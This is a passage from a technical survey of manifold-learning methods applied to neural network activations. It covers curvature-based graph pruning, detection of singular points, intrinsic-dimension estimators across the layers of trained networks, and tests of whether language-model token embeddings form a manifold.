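| Cassini oval | 0% / 100% | 10.9% / 100% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Swiss roll | 0% / 100% | 14.8% / 100% | 2.3% / 40.0% |
| Two paraboloids | 0% / 100% | 18.0% / 100% | 34.7% / 26.5% |
| Hyperboloid and paraboloid | 0% / 89.4% | 18.1% / 98.9% | 18.9% / 73.8% |

Across all ten shapes, ORC-ManL removed no good edges and missed shortcuts on only two. A competing method that deletes edges through sparse regions did much worse on the two paraboloids, removing 63.6% of the good edges but only 8.9% of the shortcuts. Saidi and colleagues used the same ORC-ManL settings for every shape, but tuned the thresholds for edge length and density by hand for each one.

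On four of the shapes, raising λ to 0.5 made the algorithm delete 13% to 16% of the good edges, about as many as curvature alone deletes. The formula in step 4 sets the limit at 0.94 connection radii when λ = 0.5, so almost any detour exceeds it and the check restores very few edges.

Pruning also improved several later analyses. Isomap failed to unroll a noisy Swiss roll from the unpruned graph but succeeded after pruning. Spectral clustering, which groups points by the connections between them, perfectly recovered the parts of two-part shapes from the pruned graphs but produced no useful clusters from the unpruned ones. Estimates of local dimension improved in the space between two neighbouring spheres, where shortcuts were common. Pruning did not consistently improve t-SNE visualizations.

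The same paper also tests ORC-ManL on real data, where results are harder to judge. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, ORC-ManL deleted 14.9% of the edges between different digits and 7.9% of those within a digit. Saidi and colleagues point out that an edge between different digits isn't necessarily a shortcut and that an edge within a digit may be one. The number of mistaken deletions is therefore unknown.

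### A second measure of curvature

Solving a transport problem for every edge is slow. *Sobolev-Ricci Curvature* (Iwasaki and Hino, 2026) avoids this by moving the sand along a tree, a set of edges that connects all the points without loops. A tree has only one route between any two points, so a short formula gives the transport distance. The formula multiplies the length of each tree edge by the difference between the amounts of sand that the two neighbourhoods have on one side of that edge, then adds up the results.

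They tested this measure on the same ten shapes with 4,000 points each. Ollivier-Ricci curvature alone often misclassified good edges as shortcuts, in line with the 11% to 18% losses Saidi and colleagues found. Sobolev-Ricci curvature alone detected the shortcuts and kept most good edges. Both measures pruned accurately when combined with the distance check.

The comparison of the two curvatures on their own is limited by their shared cut-off, which is exactly zero at the chosen setting of δ = 0.75. Iwasaki and Hino observe that Sobolev-Ricci values are often higher than Ollivier-Ricci values on the same graph, so fewer good edges fall below any given cut-off. Some of Sobolev-Ricci's advantage may therefore come from this shift in scale, and using a separate cut-off for each measure would show how much. In both papers, Ollivier-Ricci pruning is reliable only with the distance check.

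### Whether pruning cuts real junctions

The theory behind ORC-ManL assumes a compact smooth manifold without a boundary, and noise smaller than a third of both the minimum radius of curvature and the branch separation. Under these conditions, as the noise shrinks to zero, the probability that every shortcut has a curvature of −1 or less approaches 1. The proof relies on shortcuts leaving the manifold almost at a right angle. The neighbours of each end lie along the manifold, so few of them are any nearer to the other end. The algorithm also works on the Swiss roll in the tests, which has a boundary and so falls outside these conditions.

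A junction breaks the assumptions more seriously. A corridor that meets a wall, or a line that meets a plane, leaves the other piece at a right angle. The proof uses this angle to identify shortcuts, but at a junction it can also occur at a real connection.

Whether the algorithm cuts the junction depends on how many sample points lie near it. If two well-sampled lines cross at a right angle, points close to the crossing share most of their neighbours, so the edges between them have high curvature and the algorithm keeps them. If an edge between the lines becomes a candidate for removal, the distance check restores it, because the detour through the crossing is at most 1.41 times as long as the edge.

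However, the algorithm deletes a true connection if two dense clusters touch at one point and the sample has only one edge through it. All the other neighbours of one end are three edges from those of the other end, so the curvature is −2. Without this edge there is no route between the clusters, so the detour is infinite. An edge that jumps a real gap between two clusters would have the same curvature and detour length. No rule that uses only the graph can distinguish the two cases, though more samples near the point of contact would separate them.

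The published tests do not show how often this happens, because Saidi and colleagues describe none of their ten shapes as having a junction, and Iwasaki and Hino reuse the same ten. The zero rate of false removals therefore applies only to bends, gaps and near-contacts. If a pruned graph of activations is in two pieces, that is weak evidence for a gap unless many points lie near where the pieces come closest.

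### Local homology

Finding the junctions first would help with this problem. One group of methods counts pieces, as in the plus sign example, but does so within a ring of data around each point. The ring contains the points whose distance from the chosen point is between r and s. If the data lie on two crossing lines, the ring has two pieces when the chosen point is partway along a line and away from the crossing, four when it is at the crossing, and one when it is at the end of a line.

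On a surface, the number of clumps is no longer enough to tell different kinds of points apart. The ring around an ordinary point is a closed loop, while at a boundary point it is a half-ring with no loop. Where two surfaces cross along a curve, the ring consists of two loops joined at two places, which together contain three independent loops. Homology is a mathematical way of counting pieces, loops and higher-dimensional holes, and local homology applies this count to the immediate surroundings of one point. On a manifold of dimension d, those surroundings look like a sphere of dimension d − 1, with a single hole of that dimension.

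A sample is only a set of scattered points, so the methods use persistent homology, which counts holes at every scale. It joins any two points closer than a distance t, fills in each triangle whose three sides are present, and does the same in higher dimensions. As t grows, holes appear and later close. Holes that last over a wide range of t probably belong to the shape, and brief ones probably come from the random placement of the points.

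Geometric anomaly detection, the method of Stolz and colleagues, turns this into a rule. The user supplies the dimension k of the intersecting manifolds and the two radii. For each point, the method counts the holes of dimension k − 1 that last for a range of t longer than s − r. It labels the point a boundary point if there are no such holes, an ordinary point if there is one, and an intersection point if there is more than one.

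Stolz and colleagues tried the rule on 6,040 shapes of the molecule cyclo-octane, each described by 24 coordinates. Chemists already knew that these shapes form a sphere and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside) that meet along two circles. The points marked as intersections clustered around those circles. In a second test, on 5,456 points from a surface that crosses itself in four places, the marked points lay along the four crossings. Both results are presented as pictures, with no count of errors. Some imprecision is unavoidable, because a ring with inner radius r contains four clumps when it is centered on any point less than r from a right-angled crossing of two lines.

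A single pair of radii also suits some parts of a dataset better than others. *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (von Rohrscheidt and Rieck, 2023) addresses this with a score called Euclidicity. The method estimates the local dimension at each point, then compares the ring around the point with a flat ring of the same size and dimension, filled with random points. Both rings contain the same number of points, so gaps that arise by chance affect both. The method matches the holes of one ring to those of the other and takes the largest mismatch in the values of t at which they appear or close. The score is the average of this mismatch over many pairs of radii, up to the distance of the 50th neighbour. A high score marks a point whose surroundings do not look flat.

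On a doughnut surface pinched to a point, the score picked out the pinch, even in samples of 500 points. Another experiment used two spheres glued together at one point, in dimensions 2, 3 and 4, and compared the gluing point's score with those of 50 random points. The gluing point always scored far higher than the rest. This is weaker evidence than finding the gluing point through a search, because it was deliberately included among the points scored. A search through thousands of ordinary points would turn up more high scores by chance. On the two-dimensional spheres, a version of the score with fixed radii also found the gluing point, but it gave many ordinary points high scores too.

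### Testing for a flat disc

Persistent homology becomes very slow as the dimension rises. For k points around a d-dimensional manifold, the running time can grow as k to the power 3d + 3, so with 50 points each extra dimension can multiply that time by 125,000. In higher dimensions, the hole in a sphere also lasts over a shorter range of t, which makes the hole harder to distinguish from random gaps.

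*HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) replaces the count of holes with a statistical test. It takes all points within a radius r of a given point and uses local PCA to estimate the dimension and flatten the neighbourhood. It then measures how unevenly the flattened points fill a disc of that dimension and computes the probability that a uniform sample of the same size would look at least as uneven. A small probability marks the point as singular. At the crossing of two lines, PCA finds two dimensions, but the points form a plus sign instead of filling a disc, so the test marks the crossing as singular.

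The computation this test requires grows linearly with the number of coordinates. On the cyclo-octane data, the test took 5 seconds on a laptop and found the same two circles. The first author on the geometric anomaly detection paper told Lim and colleagues that their method had needed at least several hours on parallel processors.

Their accuracy tests used solid balls (whose boundary counts as singular), pairs of crossing spheres, and pairs of crossing discs, all of varying dimension. The AUC was at least 0.89 in every case, meaning that a randomly chosen singular point scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 89% of the time. Where singular points are rare, a method with this AUC could still flag more ordinary points than singular ones.

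HADES can also test whether a whole dataset contains singular points. On a manifold, about 1% of the points should have a p-value below 0.01 by chance, so a larger share suggests singular points. With 8,000 points per dataset, a statistic of this kind perfectly separated manifolds from shapes with singularities, while two more general tests of the same p-values reached an AUC of only about 0.7.

Lim and colleagues prove that the point-by-point test works for two smooth manifolds of equal dimension that cross at an angle. The proof doesn't cover a corridor that opens into a room, because their dimensions differ. HADES also flags anything that is not an evenly filled disc, including sharp corners. Local homology treats the corner of an L as an ordinary point, because a ring around the corner still contains two clumps. Which result is more useful depends on the next method, since graph distances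 remain valid around a corner but there is no tangent direction at the corner itself.

Uneven density can also produce high scores on the test. When Lim and colleagues applied it to images of handwritten digits, irregular handwriting, which has few close variants in the data, scored highest. A sparse region of a smooth surface might score high for the same reason.

### The room with a corridor

In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) test several methods on a noisy sample from a square room with a winding corridor attached, to prepare for analysing a trained game-playing agent. Like Robinson and colleagues, they estimate local dimension from the slope of a log-log growth curve of neighbour counts. The estimate drops from 2 in the room to 1 in the corridor, which makes the two regions easy to tell apart, although it runs low at the corridor's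 sharpest bends. Other standard estimators gave somewhat different values, so the change in dimension is more informative than the exact values.

The doorway, the singular point where the corridor meets the room, is much harder to find because the slope there is close to 2, as it is in the middle of the room. Floor points soon outnumber corridor points as the radius grows. The doorway has only half a disc of floor around it, but this lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. A map of estimated dimension therefore shows the room and the corridor but does not mark the doorway.

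Curry and Speranzon recover some of this information by smoothing the growth curve and taking its derivative, which gives a slope at every radius instead of one slope per point. For a point in the middle of the corridor, the slope starts at 1 and begins to rise at a radius of about 0.3, where the ball first reaches the room. For a point farther from the room, the same rise would appear at a larger radius. The shape of the curve reflects what surrounds a point at several distances, so grouping points by shape can separate those near the junction from those in the middle of the room, even if their estimated dimensions agree.

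Curry and Speranzon describe the resulting boundaries and singular points as coarse. HADES located them much more precisely on the room with a corridor and on an hourglass whose two halves meet at a narrow neck. Curry and Speranzon still prefer the derivative for network activations because, they say, HADES does not scale well to high-dimensional data. That is hard to reconcile with the running times of Lim and colleagues, who processed 6,000 images with 100 coordinates each in under a minute. A shortage of data is a more plausible obstacle, because checking whether a neighbourhood is evenly filled requires a great many points in dozens of dimensions.

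### From test shapes to activations

The pruning tests used curves and surfaces with two or three coordinates, and the glued spheres had at most four dimensions. Activations can have thousands of coordinates, and the local dimension in a language model can exceed 50, as around the token "#" in GPT-2's embedding table. Many of the test samples were also spread evenly over the shape, whereas a language model's activations are spread very unevenly because some words and topics are much more common than others.

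Noise that is harmless in three dimensions can break the conditions in thousands of dimensions. For a circle of radius 1, the theory of ORC-ManL requires every point to lie less than 0.33 from the curve. The earlier noisy circle in 4,096 dimensions breaks this condition because its noise moves a typical point by 0.64. Projecting the data onto a few directions reduces the noise, but it may also make separate pieces overlap, creating crossings that the original data do not have.

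The number of points needed rises even faster. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck used 20,000 points for the two-dimensional spheres and ten times as many for each further dimension, to keep the density the same. At that rate, a pair of ten-dimensional spheres would need two trillion points. For MNIST, they assumed ten dimensions and used batches of 1,000 images. The scores varied widely from image to image, but we can't count how many of the high scores mark real singular points because the shape of the data is unknown.

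Concept manifolds have the opposite problem: they are low-dimensional but may have only a handful of points. In the idealized circle of seven weekdays, joining each day to its two nearest neighbours gives every edge a curvature of −2. All seven edges become candidates for deletion and no detours remain, so ORC-ManL deletes the entire circle. With four neighbours per day, no edge has a curvature below 0.3, so it deletes nothing. In Saidi and colleagues' tests, which used 4,000 points per shape, the method lost less than 1% of good edges at k = 10 and none at k = 20, which is impossible with seven points.

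## Dimension estimates across the layers of trained networks

Methods that locate junctions need many points around each one, and samples of activations rarely provide them. Most researchers who study trained networks have therefore estimated only a single intrinsic dimension for each layer. In many networks, this estimate rises over the early layers and falls later. Researchers now dispute whether this pattern reflects the dimension of any manifold.

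### Three estimators

The three common estimators all use the growth rule that defines local dimension. They compare a point's distances to its near neighbours rather than counting the points within a radius. These distances become more nearly equal as the dimension rises.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours. For each of N points, let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are evenly spread out to the second neighbour, μ has the probability density

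f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

and the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable is

d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

If every point's second-nearest neighbour is 10% farther away than its nearest, the logarithm of each distance ratio is 0.0953 and the estimate is about 10. If the second-nearest neighbour is only 1% farther away, each logarithm is 0.00995 and the estimate is about 100. In real data the ratios vary from point to point. On a ten-dimensional manifold, half of them are below 1.07.

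The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, applies the same idea to k neighbours. If Tᵢ is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

d = 1 / [average of log(T_k / Tᵢ) over i = 1, …, k − 1]

If a point's nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the natural logarithms of 1.2/1.0 and 1.2/1.1 are 0.182 and 0.087, and the inverse of their mean gives a dimension of about 7.4. Averaging over all points gives an estimate for the layer.

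GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues published in 2022, compares the k-th neighbour with the 2k-th. The ratio μ of their distances has the density

f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B is the beta function, which here only makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer searches for the d that fits the observed ratios best. With k = 1 the formula reduces to TwoNN. For large k there is a shortcut: a ball with twice as many points has about twice the volume, so d is roughly log 2 / log μ. If the 64th neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 10.

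### Scale and bias

GRIDE's advantage is that k sets the scale of the measurement. At very short distances noise dominates, as in the earlier example of a noisy circle in 4,096 dimensions. At long distances, bends and changes in density distort the estimate. Researchers usually compute the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it hardly changes. With TwoNN, they can instead discard points at random, which increases the distance between the remaining neighbours.

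Even on noiseless data, the estimates are too low in high dimensions. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) advise treating any TwoNN value above about 20 as a lower bound. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured the error on samples of 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and the MLE underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. The number of coordinates in the surrounding space made little difference.

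The edge of the ball causes much of the problem. In 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, and a point's nearest neighbour among 5,000 is about a full radius away. Most of the space searched for neighbours is therefore outside the ball and empty, so the neighbour count grows more slowly with distance than the true dimension implies.

### The rise and fall across layers

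Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 500 images from each of seven categories, estimated the dimension for each category separately and averaged the results. In nearly all the networks, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output, a shape they called a hunchback.

Two controls suggested that the curve's shape came from learning. The curve was flat in a network with random weights, and the estimate for the last hidden layer stayed high in a network trained on shuffled labels. Across the trained networks, the estimate for that layer had a correlation of 0.94 with the error rate on new images, so networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors.

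In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found that the dimension estimate peaks in the early layers of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They studied transformers trained on protein sequences (ESM-2) and images (iGPT). The peak appeared early in training, and the estimate for the middle layers fell only later. The layers just after the peak were the best for recognizing related proteins and classifying images.

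Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, interpret the peak in dimension as the place where a language model first forms an abstract representation of its input. They ran 20-token passages from three text collections through five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of the last token's activations. In most of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and ended by layer 20.

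Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations to find out what the layers encode. Around the peak in dimension, the classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words in it. Their accuracy was at or near its best there for detecting swapped words, out-of-place words and clauses in an implausible order. Models whose peak came earlier tended to predict the next token better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. The peak almost disappeared on text with its words shuffled.

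These results are consistent with a change in processing, but they don't establish that higher dimension causes it. They also conflict with the findings of Valeriani and colleagues, who found the most meaningful representations in the lower-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the conflict is partly due to differences in method, since the earlier study averaged over all tokens and judged layers by nearest neighbours.

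Studies from 2026 still find such profiles. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) compared layers by how well their activations predict brain recordings of people listening to stories. Across the layers of six language models, the rank correlation between GRIDE dimension estimates and prediction accuracy was 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrodes on the brain's surface. Training models to predict brain activity raised both their dimension estimates and the semantic content of their activations. This links dimension and semantic content more closely, although the training could have changed each separately.

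*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports the rise and fall in dimension in six small language models, using about 1,800 activations per layer. The table compares these estimates with the earlier ones.

| Networks | Estimator | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Ansuini and colleagues) | TwoNN | 100–120 in the VGG and ResNet families | 12–25 in the last hidden layer |
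| ESM-2, three sizes (Valeriani and colleagues) | TwoNN | about 20, 25 and 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT, three sizes (Valeriani and colleagues) | TwoNN | about 25, 28 and 32 | about 22 |
| Six small language models (*Latent Semantic Manifolds*) | MLE | 23–30 | 11–17 in the final layer |

Most of the peak values are above 20, so they are probably underestimates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds*, in the last row, takes the low numbers as support for its smooth manifold. They support low dimension, but not smoothness or connectedness. For example, one sphere, two separate spheres and two spheres glued at a point all give an estimate of about 2.

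### Why a true rise is impossible

Schulte and Rügamer accept the measurements but argue that they cannot be tracking intrinsic dimension. Their argument concerns the pointwise dimension, the quantity that TwoNN, the MLE and GRIDE all approach as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods shrink. If P(x, r) is the probability that a data point falls within distance r of x, the pointwise dimension at x is

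d(x) = limit of log P(x, r) / log r as r shrinks to 0

On an evenly filled manifold, this is the manifold's dimension.

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that f never moves two points more than L times as far apart as they were. Matrix multiplication, convolution, the ReLU, pooling and the usual normalization steps all have this property, and so does any chain of them. A Lipschitz function cannot raise the pointwise dimension, and the proof takes only a few steps:

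1. Everything within r/L of x lands within r of f(x).
2. The probability within r of f(x) is therefore at least P(x, r/L).
3. If P(x, r/L) shrinks like (r/L)^d, it equals r^d times a constant, because L is fixed.
4. The probability around f(x) thus shrinks no faster than r^d, so the dimension there is at most d.

A Lipschitz layer can lower the dimension, as when the ReLU flattened part of a disc onto a line, but it cannot raise it. A map that is only continuous can. For example, a space-filling curve continuously maps a line segment onto a full square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2, but it is not Lipschitz because it stretches some tiny distances by unlimited factors.

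If each layer is a Lipschitz function of the previous one, the true dimension never increases from layer to layer. If an estimator underestimated the dimension but still gave larger values for larger true dimensions, its estimates would never increase either. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that even the relative heights of the published curves are not evidence about the true dimension.

The theorem also rules out the mixing of separate manifolds as an explanation for the rise. Pointwise dimension depends only on the immediate surroundings of a point, so the proof applies to each piece of a union of manifolds. It also covers stratified spaces, because it does not require a manifold. As a check, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension separately for seven ImageNet classes in ResNet-34, an image classifier, and these estimates also rose over the layers.

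### Self-attention and the last token

Self-attention, a step in transformers, is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Each token's new activation includes a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights depend on products of pairs of activations. Doubling all the activations quadruples these products, so the output's sensitivity to its inputs has no fixed limit. Self-attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and Llama, Mistral and Pythia, three families of language models in these studies, keep its inputs bounded by normalizing activations just before it. The Lipschitz assumption is therefore reasonable for these models.

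Measuring only the last token's activation, as researchers usually do, is a bigger problem, because each layer computes that activation from the previous layer's activations for all the tokens so far. The last token's activation at one layer is therefore not a function of its activation at the previous layer alone, so the theorem does not apply to the sequence of last-token activations.

In an idealized two-token input, the first token's activation varies along a line, while the last token's starts out constant, a single point of dimension 0. If attention copies some of the first token's activation into the last token, the last token's activations spread out along a line, of dimension 1. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the two tokens' activations taken together had dimension 1 all along.

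The same gap affects averages over tokens and the single summary token that researchers often use for vision transformers. The contradiction still holds for convolutional networks such as ResNet-34, because the measured activation is the whole layer. For language models, Schulte and Rügamer give a separate argument that does not depend on the theorem.

### Zero dimension for finite vocabularies

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its embedding table is a finite set of points. A ball of small enough radius r around any of them contains no other, so the probability inside it stays at a fixed value c as r shrinks. The pointwise dimension is the limit of log c / log r, which is 0 because log c stays fixed while log r goes to minus infinity.

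The argument extends to every later layer. The possible finite sequences of tokens are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each sequence produces one activation at each position, so the possible activations at a layer are countable too. Any probability distribution over a countable set puts all its weight on individual points, so the pointwise dimension is again 0 wherever data occur. The Hausdorff dimension, a standard definition for whole sets, is also 0, so in a model that reads tokens the true dimension does not rise at any layer.

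Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images. They regard the finite number of digital images as a by-product of storage, because light and colour vary continuously. Tokens have no comparable intermediate values. The calculation would give zero for stored images too, so treating the two differently is a judgement about which idealization suits which data.

The activations can still lie near a manifold. The points in a plane with rational coordinates also form a countable set of dimension 0, yet they come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. But the argument does rule out defining the dimension of a language model's activations as a limit at ever smaller distances. No experiment comes near that limit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, while a typical study uses 10,000 sequences.

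### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer looked for what else could produce these curves if they do not show the true dimension. They took the last token's activation for 10,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They computed GRIDE at six scales, comparing distances to pairs of neighbours from the first and second up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates again rose in the early layers and declined later.

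The distances used to compute the estimates grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, distances to the nearest neighbours grew by about as much as distances to the farther ones, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.1 give a TwoNN estimate of about 10. If both distances grow by 1, to 2.0 and 2.1, the estimate rises to about 20.

Schulte and Rügamer considered several causes:

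- The number of coordinates cannot explain the curve in these language models, because it is 4,096 at every layer. In image classifiers, layer width and estimated dimension also follow different curves.
- The angles between activations change little. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.
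- The lengths of the activations grow over the layers in much the same way as the neighbour distances do.

They think the distances probably grow because the activations get longer. However, longer activations alone cannot change the estimates, because multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves all the ratios unchanged. In the convolutional networks, activations also tend to get shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rise early on. To affect the estimates, the growth has to be uneven, for instance by spreading the activations into directions in which they previously varied little.

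Entropy measures this kind of spread. Schulte and Rügamer centred the activations of a layer, found the share p of the total variance along each principal direction, and computed

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy S is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction, 2.3 if it is spread equally over 10 directions, and 4.6 if it is spread equally over 100. Entropy rose and fell across the layers of the three language models much as the GRIDE estimates did, and the match was similar in convolutional networks and vision transformers. A Lipschitz layer can raise entropy, so the entropy curve contradicts no theorem. The researchers propose reading the dimension curves as a sign of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

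The match is suggestive, but an older result shows that entropy cannot be the whole explanation. Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations as the activations in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. The cloud must have essentially the same entropy as the activations, because entropy depends only on those quantities. But TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18 for the activations and a value two orders of magnitude larger for the cloud. They also found that the number of principal directions needed to cover 90% of the variance followed a similar curve in trained and untrained networks, whereas the TwoNN curve was flat in untrained ones. Distances between near neighbours evidently reflect some structure that the overall spread of variance does not capture.

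### Dimension at a chosen scale

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that an estimate from a finite sample can describe the shape of the data at a certain scale without being the limit at zero distance. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the core of this reply in an appendix, which points out that stretching one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor can reduce the measured dimension to one without changing the true dimension. It also attributes apparent rises in dimension near the input to estimating from a discrete set of points.

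A layer can also raise the estimate. Suppose 1,000 points fill a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide. The typical gap between neighbours is several times the width, so TwoNN gives about 1. A layer that stretches the width 10,000-fold turns the strip into a square, and the estimate becomes 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 10,000, and the true dimension is 2 before and after. The rise still reflects a real change, because variation across the width was negligible before the layer and now matters as much as variation along the length.

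On this reading, the published curves may be informative, but only together with the scale at which they were measured. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing k, usually around 32, from a range where the estimate was stable, and by checking that halving or doubling k changed the results little. Their comparison with shuffled text is harder to interpret because they sometimes used a very different k for the shuffled version, such as 128 instead of 32.

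### Word clusters in language models

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Osman, Baroni and Macocco tested how strongly dimension estimates depend on scale. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun. The datasets ranged from one in which every passage ended in the same noun to one in which every passage ended in a different noun. The researchers applied GRIDE to the activation of the final noun in eight language models.

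Activations of the same word in different contexts tend to form a cluster, so the estimate depends on whether a point's neighbours belong to its own cluster. Let n be the number of different nouns, N the number of passages and K the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares. Each noun then has N/n passages. If K is smaller than N/n, both neighbours can be the same noun, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context. Once K reaches N/n, the farther neighbour must be a different noun. Once K reaches twice that number, both must be, and the estimate describes how words lie relative to each other. The switch should therefore begin at

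n = N / K

Adding nouns lowered the dimension estimate when there were few, then raised it until the effect levelled off. In all eight models, the switch from falling to rising occurred where this formula predicted, with no fitted parameters. The MLE gave the same result.

The choice of words in the sample can change which part of speech has the higher estimated dimension. With K = 128, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with fewer than four passages each, and only about 43 prepositions, with more than 200 passages each. The noun estimate therefore reflected differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected differences between uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the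 higher estimated dimension.

This supports the reply to Schulte and Rügamer in part. The estimates respond predictably to real structure, and the peak in the middle layers appears both within clusters and between them, so it is not just an effect of which words the sample contains. Shuffled text has the same word frequencies but no such peak, so word choice does not explain that difference either. But a layer in these models has no single dimension, because the estimate depends on K and on the mix of words.

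Even with K fixed, the estimate can measure different things in different layers, because a point's neighbours change. In the early and middle layers, a point had nearly as many same-word neighbours as possible. In the most varied datasets, it had only 20% to 40% of the possible number in the last layers. For datasets close to the switch, the estimate also had a second, sharper peak in these layers. Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artefact of the changing neighbours. Cheng and colleagues had also seen a smaller second peak near the output, which they left unexplained. The same artefact may have contributed, because their passages ended at arbitrary words, so a common word like "the" may have ended hundreds of passages and a rare one only a few.

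### One average over unequal strata

An average over a whole layer also hides differences between strata. TwoNN averages the logarithms before inverting, which gives points on low-dimensional strata disproportionate influence. If 90% of the points lie on a 50-dimensional stratum and 10% on a curve, and all neighbours come from the same stratum, the average logarithm is 0.9/50 + 0.1/1 = 0.118. The estimate is then about 8.5, whereas averaging the two dimensions directly in the same proportions would give about 45.

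Small differences in the data can therefore look like large differences in shape. If only 1% of the points lay on the curve, TwoNN would give about 34 instead of 8.5, although both strata would be unchanged. Estimates for two collections of text could differ for this reason if the collections had different shares of source code, tables or repeated phrases.

A similar effect can arise between layers. Suppose the curve is really a thin strip, and one layer widens it into a sheet. The estimate for the whole layer then rises from 8.5 to nearly 15, even though nine tenths of the points have not moved relative to their neighbours. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the whole representation had become richer.

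Estimating dimension separately for each class, as was done for ResNet-34, or for each token, as Robinson and colleagues did for embedding tables, avoids some of this averaging. It still requires a choice of scale. A point's k nearest neighbors span very different distances on different strata, so two local estimates with the same k may describe a small part of one stratum and almost all of another.

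## Statistical tests on the input embeddings of language models

An embedding table avoids some of the problems with layer-wide averages because it doesn't depend on a choice of texts and researchers can examine every point separately. Robinson and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) did this for four open models: GPT-2, Llemma-7B (trained for mathematics), Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. About one token in a thousand failed their test for a smooth manifold. These failures may mean that the tables contain singular points, depending on the statistics of the test and on what else could make a token fail.

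### Slopes and null hypotheses

The method developed from an earlier paper. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, estimated the local dimension around each token from a log-log growth curve of neighbour counts. On an evenly filled manifold of dimension d, the curve is a straight line with slope d:

log count = log K + d · log r

where r is the radius and K is a constant. A knee in the line means that the estimated dimension changes with distance from the token. The researchers saw knees in the curves of all the GPT-2 tokens they plotted. From these curves and similar evidence for Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, they concluded that all three tables are stratified spaces.

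Random scatter also bends such curves, so the later paper uses a statistical test instead of judging them by eye. The null hypothesis is the manifold hypothesis, which here means that the tokens lie on a manifold without a boundary whose reach is at least some given value. If so, the curve should have a single slope below that radius, and any significant change in slope counts against the hypothesis. The threshold is a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a change at least this large would occur by chance once in a thousand tries if the hypothesis were true.

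The second null hypothesis is that the tokens form a fiber bundle, a smooth space built from similar small pieces arranged along a space of lower dimension. A long strip of paper is an example, with short segments across the strip arranged along its centre line. If the strip is 1 unit wide, doubling the radius of a ball centred on that line from 0.25 to 0.5 quadruples the area of paper inside it. When the ball extends past both edges, doubling its radius from 5 to 10 only about doubles that area, so the slope falls from 2 to about 1.

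Robinson and colleagues prove that on a fiber bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. They test for a rise separately at smaller and larger radii, which makes three tests in all. A token in a corridor near a room would fail one of these two tests, because the slope rises when the ball reaches the room.

The names of the two hypotheses are a little misleading, because a fiber bundle, as the paper defines it, is a manifold that may have a boundary, like the strip of paper. A token that fails only the first test could therefore still lie on a smooth manifold with a boundary.

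### Three symbols in GPT-2

The paper illustrates the tests with "#", "¢" and "$" in GPT-2. The line for "#" has a slope of about 53 and is straight enough to pass. This means the test found no significant departure from a manifold around "#", which doesn't show that the surroundings are one. In 2024, Robinson and colleagues had found a knee in the curve for the same token.

For "¢" the slope falls at a radius of about 3.9, which contradicts the manifold hypothesis but not the fiber bundle hypothesis. For "$" the slope changes at 3.8, which contradicts the manifold hypothesis, and rises at 4.0, which contradicts the fiber bundle hypothesis at larger radii. Neither symbol's p-value is below 0.001, so the paper does not report either as a failure. The three symbols illustrate how to read the curves and are not themselves evidence.

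### The tokens that failed

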